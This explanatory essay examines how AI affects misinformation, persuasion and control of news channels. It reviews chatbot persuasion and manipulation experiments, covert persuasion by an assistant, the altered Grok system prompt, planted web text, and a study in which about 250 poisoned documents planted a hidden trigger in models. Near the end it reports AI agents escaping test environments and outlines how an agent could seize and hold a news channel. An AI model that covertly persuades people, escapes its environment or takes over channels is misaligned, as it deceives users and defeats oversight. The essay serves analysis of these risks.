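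The evidence on the US midterms of November 2026 concerns the supply of sites posing as local news. Four days before the vote, the American broadcaster NPR published *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), about sites of unknown origin in key House races. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ten sites each promoted one Democrat and were part of a group of 37 that a security firm had identified. The "Kalamazoo Beacon" in Michigan had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. ChatGPT cited the network in about half of NPR's test answers, so the sites could reach voters who had never heard of them. Google's products avoided promoting them.

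A campaign volunteer could have written the sixteen stories by hand in a couple of weeks. The case shows that an invented local paper can look like an ordinary source to software, and presumably to some voters. It includes no evidence that the sites changed votes.

### One per cent or a quarter?

Meta's figure of less than 1% is far lower than one from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, but the two measure different things. *What's the harm?* (2026), a Full Fact report, says that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

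Suppose fact-checkers for the Weirbridge feed rate 10,000 posts as false in a year. Of these, 9,900 repeat 15 old rumours and the other 100 are copies of five AI-generated videos, so AI accounts for 1% of the false posts. A local charity reviews the same posts but writes one fact-check for each separate story. It publishes 20 fact-checks, and the five about AI make up 25% of them.

The real figures differ in other ways too. Meta counted only AI content about politics and social topics, which would exclude a fake celebrity selling a fake investment, but divided by all the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. Full Fact's staff choose what to check, and they are more likely to choose a striking new video than an old rumour. Full Fact's figure is also almost two years newer, and video generators improved a lot in that time, so some of the gap is probably real growth.

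Neither number measures how much of what people see is fake, because neither denominator includes true news or counts views. Bengio and colleagues say harms from AI-generated content are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a project with the University of Westminster, examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged that 94 of them gave a substantively false or misleading picture and that the other 18 were wrong only in some narrow respect. They also found that 46 of the 112 had substantial potential to cause or contribute to particular kinds of harm, including riots, fraud, abuse and damage to health, while the rest had little or none.

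Most of the fakes looked fairly harmless, even in a collection that fact-checkers had put together. The 41% with potential for harm is still a lot, but it describes only these 112 items, not AI fakes in general, because Full Fact picked examples to illustrate a range of effects. It also covers only potential harm, and the researchers did not trace what viewers did afterward. People in Britain saw the items tens of millions of times. If the total was 50 million, that is less than one view per resident in fifteen months, although the collection covers only part of what circulated.

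### Was supply ever the bottleneck?

All of this fits what Simon and Altay argued with Hugo Mercier in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They wrote that people who wanted falsehood could already find it easily, so producing more would change little. Improving its quality would not help much either, they argued, because a real photograph with a false caption already works well enough.

The Russian Twitter campaign of 2016 fits this argument. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite findings that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Doubling the number of posts might only have given the same 1% more to read.

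They reply that the campaign shows the limits of human labour. Paid staff are expensive, work slowly and can't test many versions of a message, and AI removes those limits. They add that the campaign also aimed to spread doubt and distrust, which a study of votes and opinions could miss.

The first part of the reply is only half convincing. Cheaper labour and faster testing would help an operator learn what attracts new readers, but there is little sign so far that they have. The Iranian comments of 2026 were produced with the help of AI, and almost nobody read them. The part about distrust is plausible but needs its own evidence, because the operator of almost any failed campaign could claim that it had spread distrust.

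The objection is strongest against pollution by articles and posts. It is weaker against accounts that converse, because they can reach people who don't seek out false stories, such as members of a parents' group or readers of a post about fishing. It is also weaker where there is little news. Sixteen stories would make no difference to coverage of a presidential candidate, but they might be a large share of everything written about a state legislator's views on affordability. The same applies to a small town whose newspaper has closed, or a language with few news outlets. In these cases, supply may well have been the bottleneck, and one person with $80 can now publish more than anyone else.

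## How far AI can change minds

The second premise of the argument is that AI can change people's minds. Experiments in which people agree to discuss a political issue with a chatbot support this strongly. The evidence is much weaker for situations where people use an assistant for their own purposes and any persuasion has to happen while it helps them with those.

### How researchers measure persuasion

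Suppose Weirbridge is debating whether to sell its waterworks. Researchers ask 2,000 residents how strongly they agree with the sale, from 0 to 100, and the average answer is 45. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk to a chatbot that argues for the sale. The other half have a control conversation with a chatbot about gardening. Afterwards, the first group averages 57 and the gardening group 47. The persuasive effect is the gap between the groups, 10 percentage points (pp). The first group's full 12-point rise would overstate the effect, because the gardening group rose by 2 points without hearing any argument for the sale.

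Random assignment matters because residents who chose to discuss the sale might already have been wavering. Researchers ask the same question again weeks or months later to find out whether the effect lasts.

An effect of 10 pp on this scale is a 10-point change in the average, and it doesn't measure how many people changed sides. If ten residents all move from 45 to 55, the average rises by 10 and all of them cross the midpoint. The average also rises by 10 if they all move from 20 to 30, but none of them cross the midpoint.

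Some researchers instead report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves someone from the exact middle of opinion to beyond about 64% of people, and a shift of 0.034 to beyond about 51%.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message.

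Tailoring an AI's arguments to each person, which many people fear, increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points on average, although some versions used the person's age, politics and reasons for their view. Training a model with ten times as much computing power increased it by about 1.6 points.

Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main collection of text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In one method, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change minds. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 percentage points to about 9, about the same as one version of GPT-4o. An operator with a modest budget could therefore run a very persuasive chatbot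 without using a large company's service.

Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive (10.6 percentage points against 8.3). Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction.

As the chatbots became more persuasive, their claims became less accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods probably weren't what changed people's minds, because telling a model to invent evidence did not make it significantly more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a short chat runs out of accurate ones.

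Facts may not always make chatbots more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same fact-heavy instruction to newer models in experiments with 19,145 people and found no overall gain. It helped the Claude and Grok models, but GPT-5 did much worse with it, winning over 11 in 100 people instead of 20. The chatbots still beat a real campaign advert on college fees for undocumented immigrants, raising support by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the advert.

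### False beliefs and manipulative tactics

A chatbot that can persuade people of falsehoods might also talk them out of falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 percentage points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The gap between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects and rarely refused to promote a theory.

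The participants also rated the chatbot higher when it was misleading them. They thought its arguments were stronger and that it told them more that was new to them.

When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the conspiracy theory fell below its starting point. Instructing the model to use only accurate claims cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds and left debunking almost as effective as before. Some harm remained, because a model can mislead people with true statements taken out of context. Someone who controls the model's instructions can also leave this one out. Among four newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, while the other three usually agreed.

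People were also more careful about what they would say in public. The share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a debunking chat and rose by at most 9 points after a chat promoting it. These were mock posts, so they are only a rough guide to what people would publish.

Debunking seems to work even when there is little settled evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about breaking events, including the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. People who had discussed that attempt with the AI were later less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second one.

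*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports experiments by Google DeepMind researchers with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers measured the use of manipulative tactics separately from changes of mind. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the goal of steering people's views on public policy, investments or health supplements, and for some participants they also told it to use tactics such as guilt and fear. They compared these conversations with a control group that read cards biased in the same direction.

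When the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained one, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. It was about equally likely to change people's views in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief.

The investment results were similar. Of the people who began by favouring the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, 62% after talking to the model given only the goal, and 35% after reading the cards. Health was an exception, with 55% switching under manipulative instructions, 41% without them and 46% after the cards. The researchers had invented the funds and supplements, so nobody had a long-held opinion to defend, and the switching rates are weak evidence of how easily people would abandon a party or a religion.

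### Against champion debaters

Persuading better than a skilled person who can answer back is a harder test for AI than persuading better than an advert. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several AI models with five groups of human persuaders. They included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants didn't know whether a person or a machine was trying to persuade them.

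| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

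The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage therefore seems to have come mainly from how much it could say in a quarter of an hour. That is a real advantage in text chat, where nobody has to slow the AI down. But the researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, and a real campaign's staff could paste in prepared answers.

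Participants who heard a higher share of false claims were about as likely as others to think their partner had made things up. This counts against Hugo Mercier's view that people are hard to persuade because they check new claims, at least when the claims arrive this quickly.

The AI also did better at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity.

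These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. Together, the results suggest that a single conversation loses more than half its effect within weeks and most of the rest within a year.

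### Outside the laboratory

In all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation, but a campaign has to get people to listen before it can persuade them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to recruit people with adverts on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for talking to a chatbot (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*). Of 8,253 people who saw the advert, fewer than 1% sent the chatbot two or more messages.

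They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts. That comparison is very generous to the chatbots. It assumes that video adverts keep only 1% of their measured effect in the real world, while chatbots keep all of it. Twelve experts gave a median guess of 14% for the adverts, which would bring their cost down to about $7 per voter. (This 14% concerns the move from a survey to real life, and has nothing to do with the 14% that remained after several months.)

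An assistant that people already use wouldn't need to recruit anyone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what its owner might achieve. They built their own assistant and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

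- One group used the ordinary assistant.
- One group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- One group used the ordinary assistant and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated answers about a payment of $1,500 a month as votes, the open conversation shifted 21 in 100 people, while hidden persuasion shifted only 1 in 100, which could easily be chance.

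One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers had chosen it because it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had come across the topic, so the researchers added suggested questions and economic news to the app. By the end, 40% still hadn't come across it.

But this explains only part of the gap. Even among people whom the hidden arguments reached, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about household bills is a much weaker argument than a whole conversation on the subject. Users were also slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

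This is the best evidence so far on hidden persuasion by an assistant, but it covers only one little-discussed issue. People probably hold firmer views on abortion or a presidential candidate, which would make the effect even smaller. However, the assistant was told to stay subtle, and the effect could be larger if an owner cared less about discovery and pushed harder. Post-training the assistant for persuasion might also have made it more effective.

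The participants also still had their newspapers, friends and other apps, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if one operator controlled several of these sources at once. The hidden instruction was to add arguments, but an assistant could instead leave out inconvenient facts. That could affect every answer on a subject, and users would have no odd remark to notice.

### How many conversations would move a vote

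Suppose Weirbridge's 10,000 voters hold a referendum on a basic income, and an open conversation wins over 21 of every 100 people who have one. To raise the yes vote by 1 percentage point, a campaign needs 100 more votes. It must therefore talk to about 476 people (100 / 0.21), or about 5% of the electorate, just before they vote.

If the conversations take place many months earlier and only 14% of the effect remains, each one is worth about 0.03 votes (0.21 × 0.14). The campaign then needs about 3,400 conversations, equal to roughly a third of the electorate.

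This calculation combines two studies that measured different things. The 21 in 100 comes from Velez and colleagues, who asked Americans about basic income. The 14% comes from the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured British attitudes to other policies on a 0 to 100 scale. Neither study observed a real vote, and a real opponent would have chatbots too, so the figures give a rough idea of scale and shouldn't be used as a forecast.

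Getting even 5% of voters into a serious political conversation is hard. If every voter in Weirbridge saw the advert that offered $1, and people responded as they did on Meta's platforms, the campaign would get about 88 conversations and 19 extra votes. That could decide a very close referendum, but it is far fewer than 100 votes.

Waiting for voters to bring up the election wouldn't help an AI much either. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterms. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and people asked for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%.

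### What "superhuman persuasion" means so far

AI already persuades willing strangers in text chats better than people do. It outperformed every group of people that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, and no individual persuader clearly did better than the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

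That is a large effect, but about half of those opponents were not persuaded, so it falls far short of an AI that could make anyone believe anything. The 2025 experiments suggest a limit on what the methods of the time could do. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best model, training and instructions could produce an effect of 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average set-up. Models have improved since then, so the limit may be higher now.

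These results don't settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor were right to predict that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by changing an answer about rail policy, and the donation experiment put only £1 at stake. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can talk people out of their savings more effectively than a skilled fraudster.

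The experiments also don't cover every way AI might persuade people. They tested one-to-one text conversations, which leaves out voice, video, and the social pressure of a fake crowd. They also provide little evidence about what happens when someone relies on the same assistant for years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes research suggesting that AI is more persuasive to people who use it for longer and in more personal ways. But Costello and colleagues found that frequent users were harder to persuade, although people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction.

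The mayor of Weirbridge uses her AI assistant often and trusts it, so it matters which of these tendencies is stronger. She has relied on it for two years, while the voters in the eight-week experiment had only a month to get used to theirs before the hidden persuasion began.

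## Who controls feeds, search and AI assistants

The firm behind the mayor's assistant already has her attention and trust, which any outside campaign would have to win. The third premise, about reaching audiences or holding channels, is true of owners by definition. It is less clear how much owners can change people's beliefs through those channels, or whether outsiders and AI systems can gain some of that control.

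### How a feed chooses what people see

A social media feed has far more posts available than anyone will read. For each user, software gathers candidate posts, and a model predicts how likely that user is to like, share or reply to each one. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. In code that X (formerly Twitter) published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5.

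Suppose the Weirbridge feed uses those two weights. A resident has a 20% chance of liking the notice about boiling water and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the notice scores 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235. She has a 5% chance of liking the post that accuses the mayor and a 6% chance of replying, so that post scores 0.835 and appears first. If the owner cuts the weight of a reply to 0.5, the notice scores 0.105 and the accusation scores 0.055, so the owner can reverse the order without deleting or even reading either post.

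Platform owners sometimes change how their feeds rank posts. In February 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the ranking scores of owner Elon Musk's posts by 1,000. Press Gazette reports that the use of Facebook for news has started growing again since an algorithm change made publishers' content more prominent.

People who don't own a platform can still exploit its ranking rules. Mendelsohn (2026), in *The greatest threat to truth isn't AI or fake news*, describes accounts that cut real interviews into short clips designed to spread. In one case, a 15-second clip from a friendly 23-minute business interview started a row about whether the interviewer was sexist. Mendelsohn, a communications adviser, thinks such clips do more damage than AI fakes. The essay argues that AI worsens the problem mainly by finding and cutting the clips in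 minutes, but it offers examples rather than measurements.

### Experiments that changed the feed

The largest experiments took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta let outside academics alter the feeds of consenting users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

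For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut the content users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

These results are good evidence that changing a feed for three months need not change political attitudes. But Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the feed used for comparison was not the usual one. The experiments also changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users, whose friends, newspapers and television stayed the same, whereas a platform's owner could change everyone's feed at once.

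Two later experiments on X did find effects. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) gave 1,256 volunteers a browser extension, which let them reorder feeds without X's permission. The extension used a language model to pick out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, it moved such posts down for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers compare a shift of that size to about three years of ordinary change in these feelings in the United States.

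In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American X users to either the company's own ranked feed or a time-ordered one for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the time-ordered feed, switching to the ranked one made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalty didn't change.

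Switching away from the ranked feed had no comparable effect. The feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after the switch. This may also help explain why the Meta experiments found so little, since they took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years.

A shift of a few points is smaller than the effect of one open conversation with a chatbot, but the feed's owner doesn't have to recruit anyone. If 10,000 Weirbridge voters moved onto a feed with the same effect, about 470 of them would change which issues they put first. Some of those changes would affect votes, though the experiment didn't measure how many. It also didn't establish that anyone at X intended the shift, which could be a side effect of rewarding engagement.

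### Assistants as a source of news

AI assistants have a smaller news audience than feeds. The Reuters Institute's global average is 10% a week, but the share of people who use chatbots for news is 14% in South Korea, 6% in the United States and 4% in Britain. Press Gazette reports that use is not rising in the United States or Britain. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026), however, gives a British figure five times the Reuters Institute's, from a survey by Ofcom, the communications regulator. The two surveys probably counted different things. Someone who reads the AI summary above search results might say that she uses AI for news, but not that she uses a chatbot for it.

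Use of AI for information in general is growing faster. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38% of people across nine countries had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% a year earlier. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. In the same survey, however, 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of the news in the past week (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*).

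Google sent 33% less traffic to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, and 38% less in the United States, according to figures in Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*. AI answers in search results are probably not the only cause, but readers who stop at those answers see only what the search company's software includes.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, is the main study of how accurately AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major factual errors in 20%, as the German broadcaster DW reported.

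Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants. If all four gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%. On comparable questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC's first test, in February 2025, to 37% in the later study.

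These figures date from 2025, and the companies have replaced the models several times since then, so today's error rates could be very different. The EBU wanted to repeat the study regularly, but a July 2026 article on its campaign, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, still relied on the 2025 results. An outside check on the broadcasters' judgements would also be useful, because they compete with the assistants for readers.

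Most users rely on a handful of AI assistants, mainly ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026). The owner of one of these assistants could therefore push a very large number of people in the same direction with a single update that slanted its answers. A newspaper owner who wanted the same result would have to pressure every editor in the country.

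### Grok and the altered instructions

Users of X can ask Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, a question by tagging it in a post, and it replies in public. On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, on subjects that Velez and colleagues say ranged from baseball to sinus treatments. Musk had made similar claims.

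The change was in the system prompt, text that the operator places before every conversation and that users normally don't see. A model treats this text as instructions, so anyone who can edit it can change millions of answers within minutes, without retraining the model. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this violated company policy. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to set up a team to monitor answers around the clock.

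This was capture, even if it lasted only hours, and it was very clumsy. People noticed because South Africa was irrelevant to a question about baseball, and because the replies were public, so users could compare them. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, and in private chats, each user would have seen one plausible answer with nothing to compare it to. Hidden persuasion of that sort had little effect on opinions in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, but an owner might be satisfied with keeping people from learning about a subject.

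Publishing system prompts helps only if the company uses the published text, and it doesn't show changes made through training. In June 2025, for example, Musk said that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", correct what he saw as its errors, and then retrain Grok on the result.

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched that October with about 885,000 articles, looks like a step in that direction. Grok writes and checks the entries. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the text, whereas on Wikipedia anyone can see who changed a sentence and argue with them about it. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that many entries closely followed Wikipedia, that entries on politicians and controversial topics differed more, and that Grokipedia more often cited sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable.

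An owner is entitled to publish an encyclopedia with a point of view, but readers who avoid it may still get its contents through other companies' products. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, cited Grokipedia, the encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company, nine times in answers to just over a dozen questions. Musk's company had gained a small influence over a competitor's answers, apparently without arranging it.

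### Text planted by outsiders

Other people try to influence an assistant's answers by planting text on the web, which can reach those answers by two routes. The first is training, when a company copies large parts of the web, including the planted pages, to build its next model. This takes months, and the effect lasts until the company trains a new model. The second is search, when the assistant looks up a user's question on the web and bases its answer on a few of the pages it finds. This can happen within hours of publication, and it stops when the page disappears or drops in the search results. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, stresses that getting a page cited through search is not the same as retraining the model.

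The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites that has republished pro-Kremlin material since 2022. By 2025 it had at least 150 domains in 46 languages and published more than 10,000 articles a day, according to figures collected by The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian opinion site. Few people read the sites, so researchers suspected that the articles were meant for machines. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 falsehoods from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time.

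Alyukov and colleagues (2025) challenged that figure in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*. Of 416 answers they collected from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed. Much of the difference comes from the prompts. NewsGuard's included leading questions and requests to write the falsehood as an article, so its test is closer to measuring what a chatbot can be made to say. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite such sites mainly because of data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

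If planted text mainly affects answers on subjects that few sources cover, it will rarely change an answer about the causes of the war in Ukraine, on which there are millions of pages. But a propagandist can create a subject with no reliable coverage by inventing an event. On 20 October 2026 a video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The accusation was new, so no reliable source had written about it. More than 850,000 people saw the video in a day. The next morning Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview all repeated the claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers traced the video to a Russian group, which may not have been targeting chatbots.

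The training route looked more alarming after Souly, Rando and colleagues published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and mixed doctored documents into the training text. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of every size they tested, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. People had assumed that an attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

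The planted behaviour was narrow, since the models only produced gibberish when a particular odd phrase appeared. No ordinary document contains that phrase, so nothing else in the training text trained the models to respond to it differently. But 250 pages taking one side on Ukraine or Gaza would compete with a vast number of others. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could change a model's answers about a war. It leaves open whether they could change its answers about a subject that almost nobody has written about, such as the Weirbridge waterworks.

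### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026 a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy published 124 "research papers", totaling more than 560,000 words, in nine days. *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (2026), in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, describes titles worded like questions to a chatbot, such as whether Israel is committing genocide in Gaza. Politico first reported that the site belonged to an Israeli government campaign. Responsible Statecraft then ran 12 of the papers through AI-detection software, which flagged them all as AI-written (*Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*, 2026).

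The site disclosed its backers in a small notice on its pages, which named the Israeli Government Advertising Agency and Piro, the American firm that ran the site. Piro also filed the site's papers, including *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026), with the US Justice Department, as the law on foreign agents requires. The filings included an invoice for $900,000, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. But someone who reads a chatbot's answer based on the site may never see the notice.

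Piro told Politico that it was putting accurate, sourced facts on the record. In its marketing, it offers to make clients' stories more likely to appear in AI answers. The papers had footnotes, statistics and a neutral tone, all of which seem to make a chatbot more likely to cite a page. The site also included a file that helps AI systems read it. A separate contractor working for Israel, Clock Tower X, built nine websites and then a mock AI platform to test which pages such a system would pick up, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026).

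Accounts of the results conflict. Calcalist reports that Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing Hanover papers on Gaza and antisemitism. The Quincy Institute's *Israel is paying millions to train AI chatbots* (2026) says Clock Tower X's $46.5 million contract "is working", citing disinformation experts who reviewed an analysis of chatbot answers and training data. The contractor also claimed success but declined to supply figures. Officials quoted in *A fictitious institute and hundreds of articles* (2026, in Hebrew), from the Israeli news site ynet, conceded that the results to date were far from impressive.

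These accounts are partly about different things. A citation proves that the assistant found the page, but the answer might have been the same without it. To measure the effect, someone would have to ask the same questions many times, with the planted sites available and then blocked, and compare the answers. Showing that readers changed their minds would take another experiment. There is good evidence that the campaign polluted the material assistants draw on, and its influence is plausible but not yet shown. It isn't capture, because Israel's contractors can't decide what else an assistant reads, and a newspaper's report on the Hanover Institute is as easy to find as the institute's own papers.

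### How one error becomes several sources

Planting text takes money and effort, but AI systems can produce a similar result by accident when they read each other's output. Suppose the Weirbridge assistant wrongly tells someone on Thursday that the water has passed its tests. A website that publishes AI-written local news turns the answer into a story. An AI-written encyclopedia repeats the claim in its entry on the town, citing the story. On Friday, another resident asks a different company's assistant, which finds both pages and reports that two sources confirm the water is safe, although neither page is based on a test result.

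People made this mistake before AI, when some journalists copied errors from Wikipedia and Wikipedia's editors then cited the journalists. AI makes the loop faster and removes the people who might have checked the claim at its source. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI already writes some or all of about 9% of newly published US news articles, and they expect AI agents to rely increasingly on other agents for information. The GPT-5.2 answers that cited Grokipedia show one company's assistant using text written by another's.

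If the citations are real, following them back would expose the loop in Weirbridge. In the Talarico case, Google's AI Overview repeated the accusation and cited pages that didn't mention it. Readers would have had to open the links, not just count them, to find that they didn't support the accusation.

The loop can arise without a controller, but a controller could exploit it by planting an error just once and letting other people's software copy it. The loop also weakens the common safeguard of asking a second assistant, which is a poor check on the first if both have read the same page.

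### Could an AI take a channel for itself?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other systems. Agents can therefore reach systems their developers didn't intend them to, which is a serious security problem. Controlling a news platform would take much more. An agent would have to reach the accounts that publish stories or the code that ranks them, make changes without staff noticing, and keep its access after someone complained.

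An agent that stole the Weirbridge newspaper's password could post a false all-clear tonight. By morning the editor would probably have heard from the waterworks, changed the password and restored the page. The agent would have controlled the channel for a few hours, much as the unnamed person at xAI controlled Grok. To keep control for a month, the agent would also need to control the backups and the hosting company's records, and stop the editor from printing the truth on paper.

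A company can also give an AI the job of ranking or writing what people read. The ranking code that X published in January 2026 uses a model based on Grok to predict what each user will respond to, and Grok writes Grokipedia. xAI can replace either model, so for now it controls both X's feed and Grokipedia. That control would weaken if the staff no longer understood why the model ranked one story above another and relied on a second copy of the same model for an explanation.

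## Why total control is harder than influence

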